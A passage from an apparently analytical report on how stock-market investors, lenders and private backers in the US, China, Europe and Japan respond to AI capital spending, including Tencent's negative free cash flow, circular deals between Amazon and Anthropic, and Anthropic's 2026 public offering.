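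Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou were each down about 5% that morning, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯控股港股跌6%创两年多新低 AI投入拖累利润* (2026). That could be a sign of the rational race described earlier, or investors may have expected Alibaba's next results to look like Tencent's.

### When free cash flow turned negative

Alphabet and Tencent each reported negative free cash flow for the second and third quarters of 2026, within a few weeks of each other. These reports allow a closer comparison of investors' responses than a full year of share prices does.

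| | Alphabet, Q2 | Tencent, Q2 | Alphabet, Q3 | Tencent, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading day after results | 23 July | 13 August | 29 October | 19 November |
| Free cash flow | Negative | −13.8bn yuan | −$9.1bn | −69.1bn yuan |
| As a share of revenue | – | −7% | −7% | −33% |
| Without payment timing | – | +37.6bn yuan | About +$8bn | +16.9bn yuan |
| Cloud growth | 82% | 21% | Over 100% | 35% |
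| Share price | −7.1% | Opened down over 3% | −12.6% | −6.8% |

(The fourth row leaves out advance payments for computing equipment at Tencent, and inventory, unpaid bills, tax and similar items at Alphabet.)

If American investors were more forgiving of AI spending, Alphabet's shares should have done better than Tencent's. Alphabet's cloud business was growing far faster both times, yet its shares fell further in the autumn and probably did no better in the summer. Tencent's spending was also the bigger surprise. Its second-quarter capex was 64% above the 32.1 billion yuan analysts expected (万, 2026, *腾讯Q2营收同比增长11%超预期，算力采购大幅推高资本开支至527.8亿元，自由现金流转负*), whereas Alphabet had raised the midpoint of its yearly capex range by about 8%.

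That doesn't mean American investors were harsher. Alphabet's October results included weak search growth, and its July fall came during a wider sell-off of technology shares. Alphabet's shares also had much further to fall than Tencent's. In May Tencent's shares cost 12.5 times the profit analysts expected for the coming year, their lowest valuation since 2022, so investors had already allowed for much bad news. By November Tencent's shares were at their lowest price since August 2024.

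Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had clear protection if its AI products disappointed, because it could rent the same machines to cloud customers. American companies could make the same argument. Tencent could already make a profit of more than 30% by selling capacity from orders it had paid for a few months earlier, according to *腾讯盘中跌超3%，二季度资本支出大增、自由现金流为负* (郑, 2026). It preferred to use the machines for its own models and rent out what was left.

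The protection works while computing capacity is scarce. It would be weakest if every company had overbuilt, because they would all try to rent out spare machines at the same time. Alicia Yap of Citigroup had warned in the spring that competition for market share could trigger a "massive pricing cut" in Chinese cloud services once supply caught up with demand.

### Talk and action in China

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) examines how investors treat "AI washing", which means exaggerating a company's AI work. The study covers about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, from the start of 2018 to the middle of 2025. It excludes banks, software companies and IT services, so the sample consists of businesses for which AI isn't the main product.

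They gave each company two scores per quarter:

- The talk score starts from how often AI terms appear in a company's reports and investor presentations. Qwen-VL, an AI model that reads images, then rated from 0 to 1 how poorly the pictures supported the text. A diagram of an actual algorithm scored near 0 and a decorative stock image near 1. Wen and Guo multiplied the count by one plus this rating, so vague pictures could at most double it.
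- The action score combines the share of a company's patents that are full inventions, the growth of software and data on its balance sheet, and the share of pay that goes to technical staff.

A company counted as washing if its talk score was in the top 30% of its industry and its average action score over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. About 12.4% of the observations met both conditions.

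A company whose talk score was one standard deviation higher had an abnormal return about 1.3 percentage points higher in the seven days around its earnings announcement. Wen and Guo write that this premium lasts three to six months, but their short-run test covers only those seven days. Their next measurement is after 180 days, when talk on its own was no longer significantly associated with returns. Among companies that were washing, each extra standard deviation of talk was associated with a return about seven percentage points lower. Each extra standard deviation of action was associated with a return nearly five percentage points higher.

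High-turnover funds bought into the companies that talked most about AI, while long-term holders such as social security funds and large mutual funds cut their stakes in those engaged in AI washing. These companies had also talked more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, with no sign of real business in either.

The seven-point penalty is less reliable than it looks, because the definition of washing uses information from the future. Suppose a company praises AI in its annual report and then loses its biggest customer. It cuts research to save money and its shares fall. Wen and Guo would count it as a washer that investors punished for exaggerating, although the lost customer caused both the cut and the fall. The action score also covers all research, not just AI research, and leaves out data centres. The study is therefore better evidence that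 investors reward empty talk for a few days than that they punish it later.

### New listings and chip shares

Chinese investors were eager to buy AI stocks at the beginning of 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January. Weeks later, Zhipu's shares had risen 524% and MiniMax's 488%, according to the Taipei Times, and both had more than doubled in February alone. During the same weeks, American investors sold shares in software companies and wealth managers that they thought AI might ruin.

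Investors had good reasons to pay high prices for shares in these two companies. Few developers of large language models were publicly listed anywhere, so investors who wanted to own one had little choice. Foreign models had limited access to the Chinese market. Zhipu had just released GLM-5, then the top-ranked open-weight model on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis, and private investors were valuing OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars. Gains this large can also mean that a company first sold its shares too cheaply. None of these explanations involves investors rewarding spending. Both companies' shares fell sharply in July, when a stronger rival model appeared.

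The listings drew money away from Alibaba and Tencent, according to the Taipei Times, shortly before investors turned against both companies. By May, Yu reports, investors preferred companies that make chips and other hardware. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, said buyers wanted businesses whose revenue was already surging and gave little thought to the longer term. Within one country and a few months, investors favored AI labs and hardware makers and marked down the companies that were buying the hardware.

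Chinese chip shares also fell in the third quarter of 2026, when the Star 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, lost 29% and the CSI 300 index of large mainland companies lost about 9%. Yet profits at mainland-listed companies had risen 25.7% in the three months to June. TNW describes China as the first large market where investors saw a full cycle of AI spending show up in reported profits and still marked shares down.

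This reading is doubtful. Many of the companies with fast-growing profits supply AI equipment, so their shareholders were benefiting from other companies' capex. The Star 50 had also risen 76% in the previous quarter, so even after falling 29% it was about 25% higher than before the rise. TNW itself mentions weak demand, the property slump, tighter tax enforcement and many new listings that absorbed investors' money.

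### Europe's exposure through suppliers

Investors in Europe have few local AI budgets to react to. No European company runs data centres on the scale of the American hyperscalers, but several sell to them or to their suppliers. The best known is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Investors who own a supplier see capex differently from investors who own the company doing the spending. Suppose Harrow Cloud, the invented company from earlier, adds $10 billion to its budget and spends $500 million of that on cooling equipment from a European manufacturer that keeps 15% of its sales as profit. The manufacturer earns $75 million whether or not Harrow's new servers pay for themselves, so its shareholders can welcome a budget that Harrow's shareholders would oppose. Their risk is that Harrow overspends this year and therefore orders nothing next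 year.

A European supplier's shares can therefore reasonably rise after a hyperscaler raises its budget even if investors think the spending is wasteful, as long as they expect it to continue for several years, so the rise doesn't show that European investors think the spending is wise.

Europe has barely started building its own AI infrastructure. The European Commission has committed €20 billion to AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models, and received 77 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 member states. Construction of the first should start in 2027. TNW expects Europe to see how such spending affects its accounts several years after China did. Where governments fund the sites, there may be no shareholders to react.

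### Japan's weaker penalty

MSCI (2025), a company that compiles share indexes, compared the long-run share returns of companies whose assets, capex and share count grew slowly with those of companies that expanded faster. The slower-growing companies had better returns in the United States, Europe and emerging markets, while the difference was smaller in Japan. The advantage of slow capex growth was largest in the United States, which is the opposite of what one would expect if American investors were unusually fond of spending.

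MSCI suggests that the Japanese result reflects a long habit of corporate spending and cross-shareholdings, the stakes that Japanese companies hold in one another. A company that owns a partner's shares to maintain a business relationship is unlikely to sell them because of a wasteful factory, so waste may affect the share price less. MSCI adds that corporate governance reforms in 2021 appear to have begun changing this.

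SoftBank, the investment group led by Masayoshi Son, is the Japanese company most closely tied to AI. But its share price is a poor guide to how Japanese investors judge capex, because the shares are largely a bet on OpenAI's next valuation. SoftBank's reported profits have come mostly from paper gains on its OpenAI stake, according to Asia Tech Review. If SoftBank puts $10 billion into OpenAI and other investors value the lab 20% higher at the next funding round, SoftBank can report a $2 billion gain even if no customer has spent more on AI.

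Son told a forum in Tokyo that AI would more than repay trillions of dollars of investment if it came to generate a tenth of the world's economic output, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*. "Where is the bubble?" he asked. Investors who disagree with him can sell their SoftBank shares, so those who remain probably tend to agree with him, wherever they live.

### Returns on heavy investment in 43 markets

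MSCI's regional finding is part of a larger body of research on the asset growth effect, the tendency of companies whose assets grow fastest to have lower share returns over the following year. In the United States between 1968 and 2003, the fastest-growing tenth of companies underperformed the slowest-growing tenth by 13% a year.

In *The asset growth effect*, Watanabe, Xu and colleagues (2012) tested whether the same pattern holds in 42 markets outside the United States, using data from 1982 to 2010. Each year they sorted companies into ten groups by how fast their assets had grown, then compared share returns over the next year. When they pooled all the markets, the slowest-growing group beat the fastest by 6.4 percentage points. When they sorted companies within each country and averaged the results, the gap was 3.5 points.

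The gap ranged across countries from 11 points in favour of slow growers to 11 points in favour of fast growers. Counting the United States, slow growers did better in 30 markets and fast growers in 13. The gap in favour of slow growers was larger in developed markets and in those where share prices carried more information about individual companies. *Market Development and the Asset Growth Effect* (Titman, Wei and Xie, 2013) also found a stronger effect in countries with more developed financial markets.

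Both teams tested whether the effect comes from overspending. If it came from managers expanding their firms at shareholders' expense, it should be strongest where shareholders have the least protection. Titman and colleagues found no link with corporate governance, and Watanabe and colleagues found only weak and sometimes conflicting evidence of one. Both prefer an explanation based on the cost of capital, which doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

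Two hypothetical companies own equipment that earns 25 cents a year on each dollar and loses 10 cents of its value. After a year, the cash earned and the remaining value add up to $1.15 for each dollar of equipment. The first company expands slowly, and buying and installing another dollar's worth of equipment costs it $1.05. The second expands twice as fast, which raises its cost to $1.10.

- The first company earns 1.15 ÷ 1.05 − 1, or about 9.5%.
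- The second earns 1.15 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or about 4.5%.

A sensible manager would expand as fast as the second company only if its investors accepted a 4.5% return. The second company's shares then return less than the first's because its investors accepted a lower return from the start. On this view, the effect is stronger in developed markets because managers there know their cost of capital better or consider it more carefully.

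Chou, Ko and Rhee disagree in *National cultures and the asset growth effect*, which tests the role of culture directly in 41 countries from 1986 to 2013. They used two scores from a set of international surveys. Individualism measures how far people see themselves as independent of their group, and psychologists link it to overconfidence. Uncertainty avoidance measures how uncomfortable people are with not knowing what will happen. They expected overconfident managers who don't mind risk to overinvest, and they found a larger effect in individualistic countries and in those with low uncertainty avoidance. Once they included the two scores, market development no longer explained any of the differences between countries. The effect was also concentrated among companies with little debt, whose managers have more freedom to spend.

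This is the best evidence for a cultural explanation, but rich Western countries tend to be individualistic and Asian ones mostly aren't, so individualism scores are correlated with many other national traits. Huang and Sun, in *Equity financing restrictions and the asset growth effect*, found that legal limits on issuing and buying back shares explained the differences between countries better than stock market development or the legal system did. With some forty countries and a dozen overlapping national traits, studies can easily arrive at different explanations.

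The research also has limits as a guide to AI. In Chou and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.54% a month when every company counted equally and 0.26% when large companies counted for more, so it comes mainly from small companies. The research also measures returns in the year or so after a company has grown, not how investors reacted when they heard the plan. Poor returns could follow an enthusiastic reaction, either because investors were too optimistic or because they were willing to accept a low return. Japan's weaker effect therefore doesn't show whether Japanese investors are more, less or about equally enthusiastic about spending compared with investors elsewhere.

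### Culture or circumstances?

Attitudes to spending may differ between countries, but Alibaba and Tencent also faced different conditions from Amazon and Alphabet in the spring of 2026.

Chips are the most obvious difference. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and Lau said in November that Tencent had less advanced computing capacity available whether it rented or built abroad. Its next model might take longer as a result, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Tencent has no chip unit of its own. It paid suppliers in advance, which is why its free cash flow looked so poor. Lau also expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and drop substantially in 2028, and he expects efficiency in training and running models to double every year. An investor in any country who believes him could reasonably ask why Tencent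 doesn't buy less now and more in 2028. Presumably Tencent thinks it can't wait while its rivals build.

Weaker returns from cloud computing are a less convincing explanation, at least for Alibaba. Its cloud business took in about $6 billion in the quarter it reported in May, 38% more than a year earlier. That growth amounts to roughly $6.6 billion of new revenue a year, or about 37 cents for each dollar of the nearly $18 billion a year in its three-year spending plan. The same calculation for 2025, using the figures in the previous sections, gives about 20 cents for Amazon and 25 cents for Alphabet. Alibaba's figure would fall to Amazon's level if it was actually spending twice what it planned, and the American companies' growth sped up later in 2026. But on the numbers investors had in the spring, new revenue per dollar of spending doesn't explain why they preferred Amazon.

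Differences in profit might explain why investors respond differently to AI spending by American and Chinese companies. Amazon could pay for most of its data centres from its existing businesses, while Alibaba was losing money on its operations, partly because it was competing with the food delivery company Meituan on rapid deliveries. Goldman Sachs calculated that Alibaba's target for AI capex exceeded a year of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Tencent was more profitable than Alibaba but, like Meta, used most of its computing capacity for its own products, so its spending produced less cloud revenue.

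The cost of capital differed as well. In May, Amazon's shares traded at 25 times expected profits, Alibaba's at about 18 times and Tencent's at 12.5 times. A company that buys back its own shares at 12.5 times profits earns an 8% return (1 ÷ 12.5) if those profits hold steady. The equivalent return is about 5.6% for Alibaba and 4% for Amazon. When Tencent cut its buybacks to pay for AI, its AI spending therefore had to return more than 8% a year to leave shareholders better off. The same data centre could be a good investment for Amazon and a bad one for Tencent.

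This is partly circular, because worry about AI spending was one reason Tencent's valuation was so low. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase made that point about Chinese companies in the spring. But valuations also reflect China's slow economy, its property slump and its regulators. Chinese venture capitalists also invested far less in AI, $6 billion in 2025 compared with $175 billion from American ones, according to figures from the investment bank CICC reported by The Star. CICC notes that the state, which supplies much of China's money for AI, differs from private investors in the returns it expects and how long it will wait for them. That difference matters most for chipmakers and start-ups and much less for Tencent, which has paid for its data centres largely with its own cash.

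Finally, the investors may differ less than the companies do. Anyone can buy Tencent in Hong Kong, and Alibaba's shares trade in both Hong Kong and New York. If Americans valued Alibaba's shares more highly than people in Hong Kong did, traders would buy them in Hong Kong and sell them in New York until the prices matched. Many of the fund managers whom journalists quote on "Chinese" reactions work for international firms that could sell Alibaba and buy Alphabet the same day. The gap in May could mean that the same people compared the two companies and preferred Alphabet.

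Companies listed only on the mainland are a fairer test of national attitudes, because local savers own much more of them. Wen and Guo studied mainland listings to extend an earlier American study by Li (2025), and their results closely resemble his. American investors also paid a premium for talk about AI around earnings announcements, but over the next 180 trading days only companies that had invested in AI did better. Li classified about 10.8% of American observations as AI washing, compared with 12.4% in China.

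## What do lenders and the backers of private AI labs reward?

Lenders share the losses if a spending plan goes badly but not the gains if it goes well, so they judge an AI budget mainly by its worst outcomes.

Suppose Harrow Cloud, the invented company from earlier, sets up a separate company to build a data centre, which borrows the full $10 billion cost for a year at 5%. The lenders can claim $10.5 billion from the project and nothing from the rest of Harrow. Harrow can either rent out the data centre in advance or keep it for a new AI product that may not sell.

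| $ billions | Project pays | Lenders get, on average | Shareholders get, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented out in advance | 11.5 for certain | 10.5 | 1 |
| New AI product | 20 or 5, equally likely | 7.75 | 4.75 |

The new product is the better project because it pays $12.5 billion on average, and Harrow's shareholders would choose it. But at 5% interest, the lenders would lose an average of $2.25 billion of their $10 billion. To earn 5% on average, they would have to charge 60%, collecting $16 billion after a success to make up for collecting only $5 billion after a failure. Lenders rarely cover such a risk by charging that much interest. They usually ask for a signed tenant, a claim on the equipment or a guarantee from a stronger company.

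### What lenders charge AI companies

Private credit means loans that investment funds make directly, outside banks and public bond markets. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own, reports that private credit to AI-related companies grew from near zero to over $200 billion, almost 8% of all private credit.

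The funds charged AI borrowers an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. AI loans lasted about as long (4.7 years, compared with 4.8) and were about as likely to have collateral, but they averaged $169 million, nearly twice the size of other loans.

Share prices, meanwhile, implied very high returns on AI. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But both groups could be right, because a lender is repaid the same amount whether a successful company earns $20 billion or $200 billion. A company with ordinary odds of default and enormous possible profits would therefore pay ordinary interest rates and have very expensive shares.

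The comparison also mixes different companies. The loans went to firms that the data provider PitchBook classes as AI, "big data" or cloud technology, and a $169 million loan is very small compared with a hyperscaler's budget. The most highly valued AI companies mostly borrow elsewhere.

Hyperscalers have borrowed mainly by selling bonds. They sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025, most maturing in more than five years, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026). Over the same period, the price of credit default swaps (insurance against a borrower's default) rose, especially for hyperscalers with weaker credit ratings. The BIS attributes the rise to the number of new bonds and to doubts about whether the projects will pay off.

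By June, the credit spreads of some AI companies (the extra interest they pay compared with a safe borrower) had begun to widen, while share prices still reflected expectations of large gains, according to BIS's *Progress and peril*. So lenders were becoming a little more nervous in the same spring that Alphabet's shares jumped on news of a bigger budget.

The June report also warned that AI companies disclose so little about their private deals that lenders may unknowingly accept the same asset as collateral more than once. Funds that lend directly to companies had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. This category is broader than the one behind the 8% figure. Some of the funds that sell to ordinary savers were already facing heavy withdrawals.

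Alphabet has raised a great deal of outside money since then. The notes it sold in the third quarter alone came to roughly a quarter of what all the hyperscalers together sold in 2025. It also sold new shares, although Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in January that selling shares might be neither timely nor cheap for AI companies. The two sales raised about four and a half times the quarter's cash shortfall, so Alphabet seems to have raised money well before it needed it.

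Selling shares makes a company's bondholders safer because it raises cash without adding debt. Existing shareholders end up with a smaller stake, but at Alphabet's size the reduction is modest. The $40 billion share sale it planned in July would equal about 1.1% of a company worth $3.5 trillion.

### Borrowing through another company

Hyperscalers also use arrangements that keep most of the debt off their own balance sheets. The BIS described the usual structure in March. With invented numbers for a $20 billion data centre, it works like this:

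1. Harrow and some partners set up a new company, usually called a vehicle, whose only purpose is to own the data centre. They put in $4 billion, of which Harrow pays $1 billion.
2. The vehicle borrows the other $16 billion, mostly from private credit funds and insurers, and builds the data centre.
3. Harrow signs a 15-year lease at $2.4 billion a year. The vehicle uses the rent to repay its lenders.
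4. Harrow may also promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if it leaves early.

Using the vehicle reduces Harrow's free cash flow by $2.4 billion a year, whereas building the data centre itself would have reduced it by $20 billion during construction. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", because Harrow has taken on obligations much like a debt. Investors who judge companies by capex and free cash flow, as many have since July 2026, could mistake the arrangement for spending restraint and reward Harrow for it.

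If AI disappoints, who loses money depends on the contract terms. The BIS notes that many of these leases contain exit clauses. If Harrow can leave after five years, it will probably do so when computing capacity is plentiful and the vehicle can't easily find another tenant. The lenders then lose money unless Harrow or someone else has guaranteed them against the loss. Banks could lose too, since they provide credit lines to the vehicles.

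Lenders in one deal for Anthropic's chips did not want to rely only on Anthropic's growth. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt sale of roughly $36 billion arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A financing vehicle would use the money to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would protect lenders holding the safer part of the debt if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put the debt at about $35 billion and Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion. If those figures are right, more than 80% of the debt depended at least partly on Broadcom's credit, so the lenders needed much less faith in Anthropic's growth.

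### What a lab's backers pay for

People who buy shares in a private lab get the gains that lenders miss, and they have paid for growth. Anthropic's funding rounds show how much:

| Date | Money raised, $ billions | Value of the company, $ billions | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 6.7% |
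| November 2026, public offering | 81 | about 1,500 | 5.4% |

The first three rows come from *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) and the fourth from Your AI Reference (2026). In twenty months, Anthropic went from raising $3.5 billion to raising $81 billion for about the same share of the company.

Revenue explains much of that. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year around the time of the May round, so investors paid about 21 times annual revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year, and the buyers in November paid about 22 times that. Public investors therefore valued a dollar of Anthropic's sales almost exactly as private investors had. Both groups were paying for expected growth as well as current sales.

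In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, more than Anthropic ever has in one round, by selling about 14% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion. Elon Musk's lab, xAI, stopped raising money on its own after his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it in February. It can now draw on SpaceX's other businesses and on the roughly $75 billion that SpaceX raised when it listed in June.

### A circular deal, step by step

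Some of the labs' largest backers also sell them computing capacity. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon and Anthropic are a well-documented case:

1. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024.
2. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to the investment firm Inter Capital.
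3. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips.
4. Amazon builds the data centres, which count as its capex, and Anthropic pays to use them. At an average of $10 billion a year, the $5 billion would return to Amazon as cloud revenue within six months.
5. When new investors value Anthropic more highly, Amazon reports the rise in its stake as profit. Cape Fear Advisors cite a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter. By February 2026, Amazon's $8 billion had become a stake worth $60.6 billion, according to Grogan.

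The commitment helps both companies with their investors. It adds to Amazon's contracted future revenue, which investors in cloud companies have rewarded, and $10 billion a year is about 7% of Amazon's annualized cloud revenue at the start of 2026. It also lets Anthropic tell its backers that it will have the computing capacity to keep growing, which supports a higher valuation in its next funding round.

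Grogan argues in a polemical paper that this removes the usual pressure on a start-up to be thrifty. Suppose an investor owns 10% of a lab that wastes $1 billion on compute. An ordinary investor loses $100 million. A supplier with the same stake also loses $100 million, but if it sold the compute at a 30% margin, it makes $300 million on the sale, for a net gain of $200 million. A supplier gains from its customer's waste whenever its profit margin is larger than its stake.

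Anthropic's record doesn't fit this argument well. It collected 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Grogan also expected the valuations to collapse, but Anthropic's has roughly quadrupled since then. The higher valuation is weaker evidence against the argument than the rise in revenue per dollar of computing, because circular deals would also push a valuation up for a while.

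Circular deals are most worrying when the customer gets most of its money from the supplier. Amazon's investment is at most $33 billion, a third of the $100 billion that Anthropic promised to spend. The rest has to come from other investors or from Anthropic's customers, who paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a start-up had few customers of its own, the same arrangement would give the supplier revenue that nobody outside the deal had paid for.

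### Are the deals just a way to secure capacity?

The usual defence of these deals is that computing capacity is scarce. An analyst explained in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that a lab that runs short has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity elsewhere. Suppliers also have good reason to want commitments, because a data centre takes years to build and then depends on having tenants. A cloud company that builds for one large lab will therefore want a long contract first.

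The defence is sound but doesn't justify every commitment. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing new ones, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In a shortage, Anthropic could move some machines from research to customers, so it wouldn't necessarily lose many sales at first. Most of the capacity it secures is a bet that future models will sell.

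Scarcity can also make companies overcommit. The BIS warned in June that companies were signing long contracts to lock in future capacity, which would leave them more exposed if demand was weaker than expected. If ten labs each reserve enough capacity to win the same customers, suppliers will see far more demand than those customers can support.

Some commitments are much weaker than they sound. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use data centres that house xAI's computers, a total of up to $45 billion. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any one time. SpaceX's investors could easily mistake the $45 billion for guaranteed revenue.

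### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's prospectus, which it made public on 26 October 2026, gave outsiders their first full look at an independent frontier lab's finances. (It also covers safety risks and the founders' control of the company.) The totals that reporters drew from it differ because they counted different things:

- Tully adds up seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases and gets $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion.
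- Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud commitments, and up to $750 billion with chip leases.
- Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

A month earlier, Dina (2026) had reported $518 billion, based on a version of the prospectus that wasn't yet public, in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at mid-year. Its public offering added $81 billion, and companies including Microsoft and AMD bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026). The total, $229 billion, is about half of what Anthropic must pay under contracts it can't cancel. The rest will have to come from sales or further fundraising over the life of the contracts.

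At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, or roughly one dollar for every $44 of its cloud commitments. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and two customers provide nearly a quarter of its revenue. To meet its commitments, Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It has begun to offer lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In effect, it is giving up some possible growth for the predictable revenue that lenders like.

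The reported losses are mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026, largely because it had borrowed from investors with convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion through notes that convert into 1% of its shares. If the lab's value rises from $100 billion to $500 billion, the notes are worth $5 billion, and the lab has to record a $4 billion loss even though it has paid out no cash. The faster investors raise a lab's value, the bigger this loss becomes. Amazon's gains on its stake in Anthropic partly reflect the same increase in the value of the notes.

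Without that and some other non-cash charges, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion in the six months. One of those other charges was staff pay in shares, which is a real cost to shareholders. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion, and its capex was only $482 million. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies run, so its capex will probably rise. The equipment accounts for about 80% of a data centre's cost.

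### How the stock market received Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, well below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion the press had expected in October.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price. The gain is more impressive because American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, estimates that Anthropic could have raised roughly $20 billion more by charging the first day's closing price (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*). At that price, the 980 million shares in the main offering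 would have raised about $13.9 billion more.

Within a week or so the shares had fallen below $83. They then rebounded by more than 40% and reached a high of $123.20, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). Terrats runs a company that builds on Anthropic's models, but he also notes, in the sceptics' favour, that 11 of the 15 biggest American listings since 2006 were trading below their offer price a year later. Anthropic published no important new results in those two weeks that could explain such swings, so we can't yet learn much from the price about how investors judge its commitments.

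SpaceX has been listed for longer, and investors have already punished it for spending on AI. Its shares fell to new lows the day after it reported higher revenue than expected, according to Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem*. On the earnings call, Musk had brought forward his forecast of $1 trillion in annual revenue from 2031 to 2030 or even 2029. He also described the rockets, power deals and data centres this would require, including five to ten gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027. Investors evidently cared more about the cost than the earlier date. SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion on the day Anthropic listed, down from $2.1 trillion after its own first day of trading.

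SpaceX pays for data centres now. Anthropic has promised to pay for far more capacity, but most of the bill comes later, and its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year. The comparison is imperfect, because SpaceX's shareholders also own a large rocket and satellite business, but it suggests that investors may punish spending mainly when it reduces free cash flow. If so, labs have a reason to rent machines under long contracts instead of buying them, even when buying would be cheaper.

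### OpenAI's revenue and its next round

Private backers depend heavily on the revenue figures a lab gives them, and in 2026 one of OpenAI's turned out to be misleading. Press reports in September put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

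If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models and the cloud company keeps $20, OpenAI can report either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. But an investor who pays 21 times annual revenue, as Anthropic's backers did in May, would value OpenAI $420 higher on the larger figure. The choice of method also makes the two labs harder to compare. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, but part of that gap comes from how each counts cloud sales.

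OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below the company's own target, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". In a down round, a company sells shares at a lower valuation than in its previous round. This reduces the value of employees' shares and can make other investors and suppliers doubt the company just when it needs them.

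OpenAI could raise $20 billion at half its March valuation by selling less than 5% of the company, so raising that sum at a lower price wouldn't by itself do much harm. The danger is how often it will have to raise money. It has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of 2029, according to CFi.CN. Spread evenly over three years, that would be $250 billion a year, or five times its annualised revenue.

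OpenAI's suppliers share this risk, because their future revenue depends on its payments. Shares in Nvidia and Oracle dipped briefly on news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. Much of Oracle's contracted revenue is reportedly due from OpenAI, so if OpenAI's backers start to doubt the company, Oracle's lenders can quickly become worried too.

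## Do market reactions change what companies spend?

Investors' reactions can distort AI development only if managers respond to them. The best evidence that they do is that Meta cut its budget after its share price collapsed in 2022. But Meta has ignored several falls since, and so have its rivals.

### Meta backs down, 2022–23

Meta's capex, including some lease payments, rose from $19.2 billion in 2021, according to Meta's results, to $32 billion in 2022. In July 2022 the company reported the first fall in revenue in its history, according to DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff*.

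On 24 October 2022, Altimeter Capital, an investment firm with just over two million Meta shares (less than 0.1% of the company), published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg. The firm urged him to cut staff costs by 20% and capex by at least $5 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* (2022). It also wanted Meta to limit spending on the metaverse, the virtual worlds that the company had named itself after, to $5 billion a year, but encouraged it to keep investing in AI.

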